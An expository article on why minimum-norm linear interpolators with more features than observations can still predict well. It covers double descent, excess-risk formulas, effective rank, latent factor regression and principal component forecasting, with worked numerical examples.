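# Why linear predictors with far more features than observations can still predict well: the n/p term in excess-risk bounds

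## The prediction problem and the quantities that measure it

Linear regression predicts a number, the response, as a weighted sum of other numbers, the features. An analyst chooses the weights, or coefficients, from n past observations of p features each. If p is larger than n, some choice of coefficients will generally reproduce every past response exactly. Real responses contain noise, so such a fit reproduces the noise too. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) quotes a textbook as saying that such fits are "unlikely to predict future data well at all".

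Linear predictors that fit noisy training data exactly sometimes still predict well. Deep neural networks trained to a perfect fit on images with partly wrong labels also give respectable predictions on new images, and Bartlett and colleagues studied linear regression as perhaps the simplest setting for the same effect. It is usually called benign overfitting, which means that the predictor fits noisy training data exactly, yet its error on new data approaches the best achievable. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, still call it a central puzzle of machine learning. Bunea, Strimas-Mackey and Wegkamp (2020), in *Interpolating Predictors in High-Dimensional Factor Regression*, found that when a few hidden factors drive both the features and the response, fitting the noise adds an error of order n/p, up to a logarithmic factor. Papers differ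 slightly in the baseline from which they measure this added error.

### Risk and excess risk

Write X for the p features of one observation, y for its response and α for the p coefficients. The prediction is X'α, the sum of each feature times its coefficient (the prime marks a transpose). All variables have mean zero, which removes the need for an intercept. Bold **X** is the n × p table of training features, one observation per row, and bold **y** holds the n training responses. The risk of α is its expected squared error on a new observation from the same population:

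R(α) = E[(X'α − y)²]

Setting every coefficient to zero gives the null risk, R(0) = E[y²]. A method that cannot beat it is not worth running.

Excess risk is the risk minus a benchmark. Bartlett and colleagues subtract the risk of the best linear predictor, whose coefficients α\* minimize the risk over the whole population. *Prediction under latent factor regression* (Bing, Bunea and colleagues, 2020) subtracts σ², the variance of the noise in the response, which is the error of an oracle who sees the hidden factors. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) leaves the noise of the new response out of its definition of risk, so its "risk" is what the others call excess risk. Comparisons of curves across these papers have to allow for a shift of σ².

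### The smallest exact fit

When p exceeds n and the training rows are linearly independent, the exact fits form an entire flat space of dimension p − n. The minimum-norm interpolator is the member of that space with the smallest sum of squared coefficients:

α̂ = **X**'(**XX**')⁻¹**y**

The formula follows from splitting any coefficient vector into a linear combination of the training rows and a remainder perpendicular to all of them. The remainder doesn't affect the training predictions but adds to the sum of squared coefficients, so the smallest solution has no remainder. Therefore α̂ = **X**'c for some list c of n numbers, and the requirement **XX**'c = **y** determines c.

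Bunea and colleagues call this estimator generalized least squares (GLS), and Hastie and colleagues call it "ridgeless" least squares. One can arrive at it unintentionally by using gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the coefficients a small step in the direction that lowers the training error. Hastie and colleagues show that gradient descent ends at the minimum-norm interpolator if it starts from zero, because every step is a combination of training rows.

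A simple example has one observation, p features all equal to 1, and a response of 1. Any coefficients that add up to 1 fit it perfectly. Here **XX**' equals p, so the formula sets each coefficient to 1/p, and the sum of squares is p × 1/p² = 1/p. Setting one coefficient to 1 and the rest to 0 fits equally well but has a sum of squares of 1. With 1,000 features, the formula's solution has a sum of squares of only 0.001. Hastie and colleagues give the same intuition for features that are not identical. An exact fit can generally use smaller coefficients when it is spread over more columns.

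If the rule minimised the sum of absolute values instead, every division of the 1 into non-negative shares would tie. Barzilai and Shamir prove that the excess risk of this alternative can grow like σ² log n under distributional assumptions that allow benign overfitting for the sum-of-squares version.

### Bias and variance

Suppose the response really is linear in the features, y = X'θ plus noise of variance σ². Put this into the formula and α̂ breaks into Pθ, where P projects onto the span of the training rows, and a second piece that depends only on the training noise. Averaged over that noise, the excess risk is the sum of

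bias = (θ − Pθ)'Σ(θ − Pθ)  and  variance = (σ²/n) tr(Σ̂⁺Σ).

Σ is the covariance matrix of the features, and Σ̂ = **X**'**X**/n is its estimate from the training sample. The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and the superscript + denotes the pseudoinverse, which inverts a matrix only along the directions that the data span. Bias is the error from signal the fit misses, and variance is the error from fitting noise in the training data.

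Both numbers can be computed by hand in the one-observation example. Suppose the features are independent coin flips, +1 or −1, that all happened to land on +1 in training. Then Σ is the identity matrix and the variance is σ²/p, because the features have mixed signs on a new observation and their p small contributions mostly cancel. If the features are instead copies of one another, and so always equal, the coefficients are the same 1/p but the contributions never cancel. The variance is then σ² however large p becomes, so small coefficients alone do not make fitted noise harmless.

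A predictor with low variance can still have high bias. Suppose the response in the coin-flip example depends only on the first feature, with coefficient 1. The interpolator spreads this signal across all p features, as it does the noise, so it gives the first feature a coefficient of only 1/p. Its bias is 1 − 1/p, compared with 1 for always predicting zero.

### Eigenvalues and effective rank

The two versions of the example differ only in Σ, and most of what matters about Σ is in its eigenvalues. Its eigenvectors are p perpendicular directions in the space of features, and each eigenvalue is the variance of the data along one of them. They add up to the trace, the total variance. The effective rank divides that total by the largest eigenvalue:

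r_e(Σ) = tr(Σ) / λ₁(Σ)

The effective rank lies between 1 and p and is roughly the number of directions that carry comparable variance. With 1,000 features and every eigenvalue equal to 1, the effective rank is 1,000. With one eigenvalue of 1,001 and the other 999 equal to 1, it is 2,000/1,001, or about 2.

One large eigenvalue can keep this count low even when there are many smaller ones, so Bartlett and colleagues also compute it after removing the k largest eigenvalues. They write r_k for the sum of the remaining eigenvalues divided by the largest of them. In the lopsided case, r₀ is 2 but r₁ is 999, because removing the dominant direction leaves 999 equal, minor ones over which fitted noise can spread. They also use R_k, the squared sum of the remaining eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. R_k is never smaller than r_k, and the two are equal when the remaining eigenvalues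 are all the same.

### Ridge regression and principal component regression

Ridge regression gives up the exact fit on purpose. It minimises the squared training error plus a penalty λ times the sum of squared coefficients, and its solution is (**X**'**X** + λI)⁻¹**X**'**y**, where I is the identity matrix. In the example with identical features each coefficient becomes 1/(p + λ), so the fitted value is p/(p + λ), slightly short of 1. As λ shrinks to zero the ridge solution turns into the minimum-norm interpolator. (Hastie and colleagues divide the training error by n first, so with 100 observations their λ of 0.1 is a λ of 10 here.)

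Bing and colleagues trace principal component regression (PCR) to work by Kendall and by Hotelling in 1957. For a k chosen by the analyst or by a rule, PCR finds the k directions in which the training features vary most, which are the top k eigenvectors of **X**'**X**/n, and runs ordinary least squares on the data's coordinates along those directions. With those eigenvectors as the columns of U_k, the prediction for new features X is X'U_k(**X**U_k)⁺**y**.

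The interpolator, ridge and PCR differ in how much of the least-squares coefficient they keep along each principal direction of the training data. The interpolator keeps all of it in every direction, and PCR keeps all of it in the top k directions and none in the rest. Ridge multiplies it by d²/(d² + λ), where d² is the sum of squares of the training data along that direction (Hastie, 2020, *Ridge Regularization*). At λ = 10, ridge keeps 99 percent of the coefficient where d² is 1,000 and 9 percent where d² is 1. Ridge shrinks the coefficient most, and PCR removes it, in the low-variance directions, where the interpolator puts most of the noise when overfitting is benign.

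### The latent factor model

In the latent factor model, K hidden factors Z, fewer than n of them, produce everything else:

X = AZ + E,  y = Z'β + ε

The p × K matrix A holds the loadings, which set how strongly each feature depends on each factor. E is the feature noise, and ε is the response noise, which has variance σ². E and ε are independent of Z and of each other. Bunea and colleagues write E for the feature noise, while Bing and colleagues write W. The response depends on the factors and not on the features, so the features help predict it only by providing information about Z.

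Under this model the feature covariance is AΣ_ZA' + Σ_E, where Σ_Z and Σ_E are the covariances of the factors and of the feature noise. That typically means K large eigenvalues above a floor of noise. The signal-to-noise ratio compares the two:

ξ = λ_K(AΣ_ZA') / λ₁(Σ_E)

The numerator is the K-th eigenvalue because the weakest direction of the signal is the hardest to recover. The lopsided covariance above is an example with K = 1. If each of 1,000 features equals the same factor plus its own independent noise, and the factor and noise terms all have variance 1, the factor contributes a single eigenvalue of 1,000. ξ is then 1,000, and it grows in proportion to p. If ten independent factors each affected a separate block of 100 features, ξ would be 100. Bunea and colleagues show that the effective rank of the features is at most K + r_e(Σ_E)/ξ, which for the single factor is 1 + 1,000/1,000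 = 2.

The two benchmarks for excess risk nearly coincide when ξ is large. The best linear predictor does not use Z, so it does slightly worse than the oracle, but Bunea and colleagues bound the gap by β'Σ_Zβ/ξ. With one factor, 1,000 features and β = 1, the gap is exactly 1/1,001. The best linear predictor then puts the same coefficient, also 1/1,001, on every feature, which is almost the even split from the example with identical features. In the coin-flip example, by contrast, spreading the weight destroyed the signal.

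US economic statistics are a standard application. In *FRED-MD*, McCracken and Ng (2015) assembled 134 monthly series, including industrial production, interest rates and exchange rates, and extracted eight factors that together explain 48 percent of the variation. The first factor explains 16 percent and follows output and employment. The second explains 7 percent and mainly reflects interest-rate spreads and inventories, and the third reflects prices. In 22 of the series, the factors leave 90 percent of the variation unexplained. The model's second equation, the one for y, needs separate evidence. Adding the first factor to forecasts based on a series' own past improved predictions of industrial production and employment, but it did not usefully improve predictions of consumer prices after 1990.

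Estimates of K from the data also differ. McCracken and Ng chose eight. *Tail-robust estimation of factor-adjusted vector autoregressive models for high-dimensional time series* (2025) reports seven from three different criteria on the same database, and *Weak Factor Analysis via Temporally Weighted PCA* (2025) reports one, from a different diagnostic. *Bayesian precision factor models for high-dimensional macroeconomic time series* (2026) finds variance much more concentrated, with the first principal component explaining 44 percent of it among 29 quarterly series and 41 percent among 100. However, that paper uses series picked by hand from widely reported indicators with unbroken records, which may well favour series that move together.

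These data are also less over-parameterised than the label "big data" suggests. McCracken and Ng had 658 months for their 134 series, so n was well above p. p exceeds n only when forecasters use just the recent history, as in the 120-month windows of the *Tail-robust estimation* paper. A recent version of the database has 126 series, so n/p is about 0.95 in such a window. The theory of Bunea and colleagues also requires independent draws, and successive months are not independent.

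## Before 2018: keep the parameters few or compress the features first

Before 2018, the usual advice to analysts with many features was to use fewer. A formula for the error of ordinary least squares explains why. Ordinary least squares finds the coefficients that minimize squared training error, which are generally unique when p is below n.

### What each extra coefficient costs

Suppose again that y = X'θ plus noise of variance σ², now with Gaussian features. With p below n the training rows span the whole feature space, so the bias is zero and only the variance remains. Averaged over training samples, it is

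expected excess risk = σ²p/(n − p − 1).

With 100 observations, this is 0.11σ² for 10 features, 1.02σ² for 50, 10σ² for 90, 98σ² for 98 and infinite for 99.

The feature covariance Σ does not appear in the formula because least squares makes the same predictions after any invertible linear change of the features. We can therefore assume the features are uncorrelated with variance 1, which makes the excess risk the sum of the variances of the p coefficients. The variance of one coefficient is σ² divided by the squared length of the residual from regressing that feature's training column on the other p − 1 columns. This residual has n − p + 1 free dimensions, so its squared length follows a chi-squared distribution with that many degrees of freedom. The average of 1 over a chi-squared variable with m degrees of freedom is 1/(m − 2), or infinity if m is 2 or less. Here that average is 1/(n −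 p − 1), so each coefficient contributes σ²/(n − p − 1), and adding the p contributions gives the formula.

The derivation also shows why least squares does badly when p is close to n. The other features can then reproduce almost all of any given column, which leaves very little independent variation to estimate its coefficient, so least squares divides the noise by a number close to zero.

Leaving features out avoids this, but the omitted features then act as extra noise. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, give the full risk for independent standard Gaussian features as

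(σ² + S)(1 + p/(n − p − 1)),

where p counts the features used and S is the sum of squared coefficients on the rest. They credit this part of their result to Breiman and Freedman (1983), in *How Many Variables Should Be Entered in a Regression Equation?*, who concluded that the best number of regressors is a small fraction of the number of data points.

One of Belkin and colleagues' examples has 40 observations, σ² = 0.04 and 100 candidate features, whose squared coefficients fall off as 1/j² and add up to 1. For these values, the formula gives a risk that falls from 1.04 with no features to 0.12 with the 14 strongest, then climbs to 0.23 with 30 and 1.94 with 38. This assumes that the analyst knows which features are strongest. If the analyst picks features at random, the risk rises to 1.26 with ten, and using none is better than using any number below 40.

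Practitioners' advice agreed with the formula. Breiman (1992), in *The Little Bootstrap and Other Methods for Dimensionality Selection in Regression*, wrote that with many predictors it is "rarely wise" to run least squares on all of them, and that a few variables usually predict better. Burket (1964), in *A Study of Reduced Rank Models for Multiple Prediction*, had complained that with few observations, the techniques of the day could use only a handful of predictors even when many more were available.

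### Early sightings of the peak

The formula stops at p = n, but the minimum-norm solution exists on both sides of that boundary. By about 1990, physicists and neural-network researchers were computing its error across the boundary, usually for a "linear perceptron", another name for a linear predictor. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) collected this work to rebut a 2019 paper that had described the pattern as historically overlooked. It first lists a 1989 experiment by Vallet and co-workers on artificial data. In 1990, Opper and co-workers showed theoretically that, in certain settings with very many inputs, the minimum-norm solution improves as soon as one moves away from n = p.

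Researchers at the time explained the poor predictions by the spread of the eigenvalues of the training covariance, Σ̂ (Vallet, Cailton and Refregier, 1989, *Solving the problem of overfitting of the pseudo-inverse solution for classification learning*). For independent inputs of variance 1, when n and p are large, the nonzero eigenvalues lie between (1 − √(p/n))² and (1 + √(p/n))² (Le Cun, Kanter and Solla, *Second Order Properties of Error Surfaces*). The smallest is 0.25 when p/n is 0.25, and only 0.01 when p/n is 0.81. Least squares multiplies the noise variance along each direction by the reciprocal of that direction's eigenvalue, so in the second case the noise variance in some directions is a hundred times larger than it would be if Σ̂ equalled the true covariance.

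Krogh and Hertz, in *Dynamics of Generalization in Linear Perceptrons*, calculated the resulting divergence. As the number of examples falls towards the number of inputs, the added error grows like 1/(√(n/p) − 1). Close to p = n, this is the same rate as in the least-squares formula. Their noise affected the weight updates rather than the responses, but it acts through the same eigenvalues. Le Cun and colleagues found that training time diverges at the same point, because gradient descent is slowest along the direction with the smallest eigenvalue.

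The peak also appears when p is fixed and n varies. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) attributes the two peaks to the same instability. With 100 features, going from 50 observations to 100 may therefore make the minimum-norm fit's predictions worse.

Some of this early work already showed that performance could improve beyond the peak. Loog and colleagues report that Skurichina and Duin, in 1998, improved a classifier at p = n by adding purely random features, and that Duin published curves on real data in 2000 that look much like the later double-descent plots. They also note that the linear support vector machine showed no peak in the same experiments, so whether a peak appears at p = n depends on the fitting method.

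### Forecasting from estimated factors

Dropping features discards useful information if each one carries a little information about the same few hidden factors. Principal component regression, which dates from 1957, keeps all the features and reduces the number of coefficients instead. The case where the analyst observes the K hidden factors directly shows how much this can reduce the excess risk. Least squares on the factors has an expected excess risk of σ²K/(n − K − 1), which is 0.09σ² for 8 factors and 100 observations. Least squares on 90 features driven by those 8 factors has an expected excess risk of at least 10σ², because the formula doesn't depend on Σ and the factor structure therefore doesn't lower it. Bing and colleagues find the same dependence on p/n in their bound for least squares under the factor model, without assuming Gaussian data.

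In practice the analyst has to estimate the factors. Stock and Watson (2002), in *Forecasting Using Principal Components From a Large Number of Predictors*, showed when estimating them with PCR adds no forecast error in the limit.

They assume a fixed number of factors and bounded loadings, with A'A/p tending to the identity matrix as p grows. The identity is partly a normalisation, but the condition also requires every factor to keep contributing a non-negligible share of the features' average variance as p grows. Feature noise may be weakly correlated over time and between features. For a typical feature, the absolute covariances between its noise and the noise in all the other features must have a bounded sum as p grows. They also assume that least squares on the true factors would be consistent if the factors were observed. These conditions suit economic data better than the independent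 draws that Bunea and colleagues require, though they still rule out factors with stochastic trends.

Under these conditions, the estimated factors converge to the true ones, up to sign. If the number of factors is correct, the forecast also converges to the one an analyst would make knowing the true factors and their coefficients. Both n and p must grow, but either can grow faster, so p may be far larger than n. The result still holds if the loadings drift over time, provided the drift is small and mostly unrelated across series.

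Stock and Watson explain the need for both n and p by imagining that half of the problem is already solved. If the loadings were known, one could estimate the factors at a given date by regressing that date's p feature values on the loadings. The error is a weighted average of p noise terms, and it vanishes as p grows. If the factors were known instead, one could estimate each feature's loadings by regressing its n past values on them, with an error that vanishes as n grows. Neither is known, so both numbers have to be large. (The actual proof is harder than these two steps put together.)

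Their simulations show that extra features help at realistic sizes. The score measures how closely the forecast matches one based on the true factors, with 1 for a perfect match. With 100 time periods and five factors, the score was 0.93 for 100 series, 0.96 for 250 and 0.98 for 500. With ten factors, it rose from 0.83 to 0.95. Irrelevant features did little harm in the five-factor design, where 333 series, about a quarter of them unrelated to the factors, did as well as 250 relevant ones. But the score fell to 0.57, even with the correct number of factors, when the simulation combined persistent factors, correlated noise, drifting loadings and irrelevant series.

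Stock and Watson also forecast US industrial production twelve months ahead from 149 monthly series, using only data available before each forecast. For the first forecast, in January 1970, they had 121 months to fit the regression on, so p exceeded n and least squares on all the series would have had no unique solution. Over 1970–1997 the mean squared error was 0.58 times that of a forecast from the series' own past. The ratio was 0.86 for a forecast from eleven leading indicators that they had picked in earlier work as good predictors. One component gave 0.94, two gave 0.62 and three gave 0.55, so nearly all of the improvement came from two or three coefficients. This result is good evidence for compression, but the simulations are more informative about whether 149 series are better than 50. *Macroeconomic Forecasting Using Diffusion Indexes*, also by Stock and Watson, applies the approach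 to eight US series with 215 predictors.

Stock and Watson's theorems don't bound the prediction error for a particular n and p. Finite-sample bounds on the error of principal component regression on new data did not appear until 2020 for the case where the number of components is chosen from the data.

### The error from seeing X instead of Z

Extra features help in this setting because each is another noisy measurement of the same hidden factors. The benefit shows up in the gap between the best linear predictor and the oracle, for which Bing and colleagues give an exact formula:

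R(α\*) − σ² = β'(Σ_Z⁻¹ + A'Σ_E⁻¹A)⁻¹β.

The matrix being inverted measures how precisely one can know the factors. Σ_Z⁻¹ is the precision before looking at any features, and A'Σ_E⁻¹A is the precision the features add. If the noise terms of different features are uncorrelated, A'Σ_E⁻¹A is the sum over features of the outer product of each feature's loadings divided by its noise variance. Every new feature that loads on the factors therefore adds precision, and no new feature can increase the gap.

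Bing and colleagues also bound the gap in terms of the signal-to-noise ratio ξ:

ξ/(1 + ξ) · β'(A'Σ_E⁻¹A)⁻¹β ≤ R(α\*) − σ² ≤ β'(A'Σ_E⁻¹A)⁻¹β.

Dropping the prior precision Σ_Z⁻¹ gives the upper bound. The two sides differ by a factor of 1 + 1/ξ, so at ξ = 1,000 they agree to within 0.1 percent. When the K signal eigenvalues are similar to one another in size, and so are the noise eigenvalues, the simpler bound given earlier, β'Σ_Zβ/ξ, has the right order of magnitude. A linear predictor can then approach the oracle risk only if ξ grows faster than β'Σ_Zβ.

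The formula simplifies when the loadings are orthogonal with A'A = pI, all factor and noise terms are uncorrelated with variance 1, and every entry of β is 1. The matrix to invert is then (1 + p)I, and the gap is

K/(1 + p).

With 8 factors, that is 0.079 for 100 features and 0.008 for 1,000. Here ξ = p, and the lower bound is exact. With one factor (K = 1) and 1,000 features, the gap is 1/1,001, as found earlier.

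Correlated noise can stop the improvement. Suppose there is one factor, all loadings and variances equal 1, and the noise in every pair of features has a correlation of 0.1. Averaging the features does not remove the noise they share. ξ stays below 10 for any p, so the gap stays above 1/11, and with 1,000 features it is 0.092. Stock and Watson's condition on the noise excludes this case because each feature's noise covariances with the others add up to about 0.1p, which grows without limit.

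The gap depends only on the population, not on n or the training data, and every linear predictor built on X incurs it, whether or not it fits the training responses exactly. (For Gaussian data, non-linear predictors incur it too, since the best predictor is then linear; what any method can guarantee from n observations is a separate, minimax question.) The gain from more features in this setting therefore does not come from interpolation, and PCR achieves it with only K coefficients. The n/p error from fitting noise also shrinks as features are added, so an error curve that falls with p does not by itself show that overfitting has become harmless.

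## 2018 to 2019: error falls again beyond p = n, but towards the error of predicting zero

Neural networks revived interest in what happens beyond p = n. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained image classifiers on CIFAR10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, after replacing every label with a random one. A network with about 1.6 million parameters fit the random labels of all its training images, but classified only 9.78 percent of new images correctly, which is no better than guessing. When trained on the true labels, the same network also fit every label, and it classified 85.75 percent of new images correctly. Adding weight decay (a ridge-type penalty) and randomly cropped copies of the images, two common safeguards against overfitting, raised this only to 89.05 percent.

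Zhang and colleagues also corrupted only a fraction of the labels. The networks fit every corrupted training set perfectly, and their test error rose steadily with the fraction instead of jumping to the level of guessing. So the networks memorised the wrong labels and still learned something from the right ones. The experiment doesn't show how much of the added test error came from memorising wrong labels, because a training set with more wrong labels also has fewer right ones.

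Classical theory could not explain this because it bounds the gap between training error and true error. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue that this approach fails here. If noise makes even the best possible classifier wrong on 10 percent of new cases, a classifier that fits its training data exactly has a training error of zero and a true error of at least 10 percent. The gap is then at least 10 percent however much data there is, so no valid bound on it can shrink to zero, even if the classifier is nearly optimal.

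Linear regression is a natural place to look for an explanation because it is simple and because it can approximate the training of some neural networks. If training barely moves a network's weights from their random starting values, the network's output is approximately linear in the changes to those weights. Training then amounts to a linear regression with one feature per weight, as Hastie and colleagues explain. They add that this holds only for such "lazy" training. Networks usually also learn their features, which a linear model takes as given.

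### The double descent curve

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, proposed a single curve that covers both the classical advice and the neural-network results. In one experiment, they fit 10,000 images of handwritten digits by least squares, using random wave-like functions of the pixels as features and taking the minimum-norm solution when many solutions fit exactly. As they added features, test error first followed the textbook U, peaking at 10,000 features, where the predictor was useless as a classifier. Beyond the peak, error fell again to below the bottom of the U, and it was lowest in the limit of infinitely many features. They named this shape double descent and also found it in small neural networks and random forests.

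Their explanation is that extra features allow smaller coefficients, which make the exact fit smoother. In a one-dimensional illustration with ten data points, going from 40 random features to 4,000 cut the (rescaled) length of the coefficient vector from about 695 to about 159, and the fitted curve became visibly less jagged. They argue that the smoother fit usually predicts better because smoothness suits many real prediction problems.

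Double descent does not always occur. In the neural-network experiments of *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020), error most often fell steadily as the network grew, and a peak appeared once the training set contained wrong labels. The shape of the curve also depends on what error is plotted against. In *Re-examining Double Descent and Scaling Laws under Norm-based Capacity via Deterministic Equivalence*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) plotted error against the size of the coefficients instead of their number, and the second descent disappeared. In their over-parameterised experiments, larger coefficients went with larger errors, which fits the small-coefficient explanation. But in the simplest linear model, small coefficients can also go with bad predictions.

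### The excess risk for uncorrelated features

Suppose the features are independent standard Gaussians, so that Σ is the identity matrix, and y = X'θ plus noise of variance σ². For p of at least n + 2, the expected excess risk of the minimum-norm interpolator is

‖θ‖²(1 − n/p) + σ²n/(p − n − 1),

where ‖θ‖² is the sum of squared true coefficients. The first term is the bias and the second is the variance. Belkin and colleagues proved a version of this in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, and both terms have short derivations.

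When Σ is the identity, the bias is the squared length of θ − Pθ, the part of θ perpendicular to all the training rows, which equals ‖θ‖² − ‖Pθ‖² by Pythagoras. The n training rows span an n-dimensional subspace of the p-dimensional feature space. The Gaussian rows are equally likely to point in any direction, so projecting onto this subspace keeps the same expected share of any vector's squared length. The shares kept for p perpendicular unit vectors add up to n, the dimension of the subspace, so each share averages n/p. Hence ‖Pθ‖² averages ‖θ‖²n/p.

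The variance is σ² tr((**XX**')⁻¹), and its derivation is the same as for ordinary least squares with rows and columns exchanged. Each diagonal entry of (**XX**')⁻¹ is 1 divided by the squared length of the residual from regressing one training row on the other n − 1 rows. That residual has p − n + 1 degrees of freedom, so by the same chi-squared average each entry averages 1/(p − n − 1). Summing the n entries and multiplying by σ² gives the second term. At p = n and p = n + 1 the average is infinite.

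This also explains the second descent. Just above p = n, the rows are nearly linearly dependent, as the columns are just below p = n, so fitting the data requires huge coefficients. With more features, the rows become nearly perpendicular, so modest coefficients are enough.

For n = 100 and σ² = 1, the formula gives the following values. The excess risk of predicting zero is ‖θ‖², which is 1 in the fourth column and 5 in the last.

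| p | Bias, ‖θ‖² = 1 | Variance | Excess risk, ‖θ‖² = 1 | Excess risk, ‖θ‖² = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 0.091 | 11.111 | 11.202 | 11.566 |
| 200 | 0.500 | 1.010 | 1.510 | 3.510 |
| 500 | 0.800 | 0.251 | 1.051 | 4.251 |
| 1,000 | 0.900 | 0.111 | 1.011 | 4.611 |
| 10,000 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 1.0001 | 4.960 |

The variance is close to σ²n/p once p is much larger than n. With 100 observations and 10,000 features, fitting the noise adds only σ²/100 to the excess risk. But the signal shrinks along with the noise, as in the coin-flip example. The interpolator's coefficients average (n/p)θ over training sets, so the average fit keeps a tenth of each true coefficient with 1,000 features and a hundredth with 10,000. When ‖θ‖² = σ², the excess risk keeps falling after the peak as p grows, but never drops below that of predicting zero.

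Hastie and colleagues proved that the same curve holds in the limit, as n and p grow in a fixed ratio, for independent features, Gaussian or not, with mean zero, variance 1 and a finite moment of some order above four.

### A stronger signal

Compared with predicting zero, the interpolator gains ‖θ‖²n/p by capturing part of the signal and loses σ²n/(p − n − 1) by fitting noise. If ‖θ‖² is no larger than σ², the loss exceeds the gain at every p. If the signal is stronger, the interpolator eventually wins. Write S for ‖θ‖²/σ². (This measures the response's signal against its noise, unlike ξ, which concerns the features.) In the limit, Hastie and colleagues find that the interpolator beats zero once p/n exceeds S/(S − 1), and that its excess risk beyond p = n is lowest at

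p/n = √S/(√S − 1).

Substituting this ratio into the risk formula gives a minimum of σ²(2√S − 1). For S = 5, the interpolator has lower excess risk than predicting zero once p/n exceeds 1.25. It does best at p/n of about 1.81, where its excess risk is 3.47σ², or 69 percent of that of predicting zero. For S = 25, the best ratio is 1.25, and the excess risk there is 36 percent of that of predicting zero. A stronger signal makes interpolation more useful, but it also moves the best p closer to n, because adding features then loses more signal. Past the minimum, the excess risk rises towards ‖θ‖² from below.

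The last column of the table fits poorly with the idea that small coefficients explain good predictions. Between 200 and 10,000 features, the expected sum of squared coefficients drops from 3.51 to 0.06 while the excess risk rises from 3.51 to 4.96. Sterkenburg and colleagues make the related, more general objection that classical theorems connect the simplicity of a whole class of models to the gap between training error and true error, but they know of no such theorem for the simplicity of an individual model, such as its having small coefficients. Whether small coefficients help depends on the problem, and with uncorrelated features they mostly mean that the predictions are close to zero.

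### Adding features to the same problem

The rows of the table describe different prediction problems. ‖θ‖² stays fixed, so going from 200 features to 1,000 spreads the same signal over five times as many features. Bach (2023), in *High-dimensional analysis of double descent for linear regression with random projections*, points out that most of the analysis by Hastie and colleagues also compares different problems as p changes. If an analyst collected more features for a single problem, the error would follow a different curve.

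*Two models of double descent for weak features* covers that case by fixing a pool of features and letting the analyst use p of them. Beyond p = n, the full risk is

T(1 − n/p) + (σ² + S_out)(1 + n/(p − n − 1)),

where T is the sum of squared coefficients on the features used and S_out is the same sum for those left out. Take the earlier example with 40 observations, 100 candidate features, σ² = 0.04 and squared coefficients adding up to 1. If the analyst picks features at random, the average risk is 3.04 with 50 features, 0.89 with 80 and 0.67 with all 100. Using no features gives 1.04, which was the best result available to such an analyst below p = n. Here interpolation really does help, because each new feature brings in signal that previously acted as noise.

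But an analyst who knows which 14 features are strongest gets a risk of 0.12. Belkin and colleagues therefore present random selection as a model of settings where features are plentiful and each is too weak to choose over the others. The benefit also depends on the pool being small. If the same total signal is spread over 1,000 features instead of 100, using all of them gives a risk of 1.002, barely below the 1.04 from using none.

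In the randomly picked example, the error does not fall before its peak. Bach obtains the full double descent curve for one fixed problem by using correlated features and fitting on m random combinations of them. With 200 observations and 400 features, the error falls as m increases, peaks at m = 200 and then falls again. *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models* (2026) extends the exact formulas to noisy data with randomly chosen Fourier terms as features.

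Hastie and colleagues also study a case in which the response depends partly on features the analyst lacks, and adding features reduces that missing part. If the signal is stronger than the noise and the missing part is large enough, the risk can reach its overall minimum at some p greater than n. Even then, the risk rises again once p/n is large enough.

### The same limit for other covariances

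Uncorrelated features are a special case, but the drift towards the null risk is much more general. Bunea and colleagues proved that if the effective rank r_e(Σ) exceeds a large enough constant times n, then

|R(α̂)/R(0) − 1| ≤ C√(n/r_e(Σ))

for some constant C, except with a probability that shrinks exponentially in n. R is the full risk here, with the noise of the new response included. The theorem requires that the features be a linear transformation of independent variables without heavy tails, and that the response not have heavy tails either. It does not require the response to be linear in the features. It covers every well-conditioned covariance, meaning one whose largest and smallest eigenvalues differ by at most a constant factor, because r_e is then of order p.

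The proof shows that the interpolator's predictions are too close to zero to matter. It begins with the size of the coefficients. From the formula for α̂,

‖α̂‖² = **y**'(**XX**')⁻¹**y** ≤ ‖**y**‖²/σ_n(**X**)²,

where σ_n(**X**) is the smallest singular value of **X**, and its square is the smallest eigenvalue of **XX**'. The numerator is a sum of n squared responses, so it is at most a constant times n·R(0), since R(0) = E[y²].

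The denominator needs more work. The diagonal entries of **XX**' are the squared lengths of the training rows, which average tr(Σ). The other entries are products of independent rows and average zero. So **XX**' should be close to tr(Σ) times the identity matrix, with all its eigenvalues near tr(Σ). Bunea and colleagues show that the smallest is at least

tr(Σ)(1/2 − c·n/r_e(Σ))

for some constant c, again with high probability. To do this they first take a single direction v of length 1 and show that v'**XX**'v strays far from tr(Σ) with probability at most 2e^(−3n). They then check a grid of at most 9ⁿ directions, fine enough to control all the others. The total probability of failure is at most 2·9ⁿ·e^(−3n), which still vanishes because 9 is smaller than e³, about 20.

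When r_e is large compared with n, the smallest eigenvalue is therefore at least a fixed fraction of tr(Σ), and ‖α̂‖² is at most a constant times R(0)n/tr(Σ). On a new observation, the mean square of the prediction X'α̂ is at most λ₁(Σ)‖α̂‖². Let q be that mean square divided by R(0). Since the effective rank r_e is tr(Σ)/λ₁(Σ), q is at most a constant times n/r_e.

It remains to turn small predictions into a statement about risk. Expanding the square gives

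R(α̂) − R(0) = E[(X'α̂)²] − 2E[y·X'α̂],

with the expectation taken over the new observation. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the last term is at most 2√q·R(0) in absolute value, so the ratio R(α̂)/R(0) differs from 1 by at most q + 2√q. The square root dominates when q is small, which gives the theorem.

The bound can be very loose. With 100 observations, 10,000 uncorrelated features and ‖θ‖² = σ² = 1, the term √(n/r_e) is 0.1, but the expected risk is 2.0001 against a null risk of 2. The theorem establishes the limit. Predictions this small carry too little fitted noise to raise the risk much above the null risk, and too little signal to lower it much.

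The theorem does not apply when a few directions dominate the covariance. For the 1,000 features that share a single factor, r_e is about 2, far below n = 100, and with such a covariance the risk need not converge to the null risk. For the high-rank covariances the theorem covers, a variance term of order n/p does not show that a predictor is good, because always predicting zero has zero variance.

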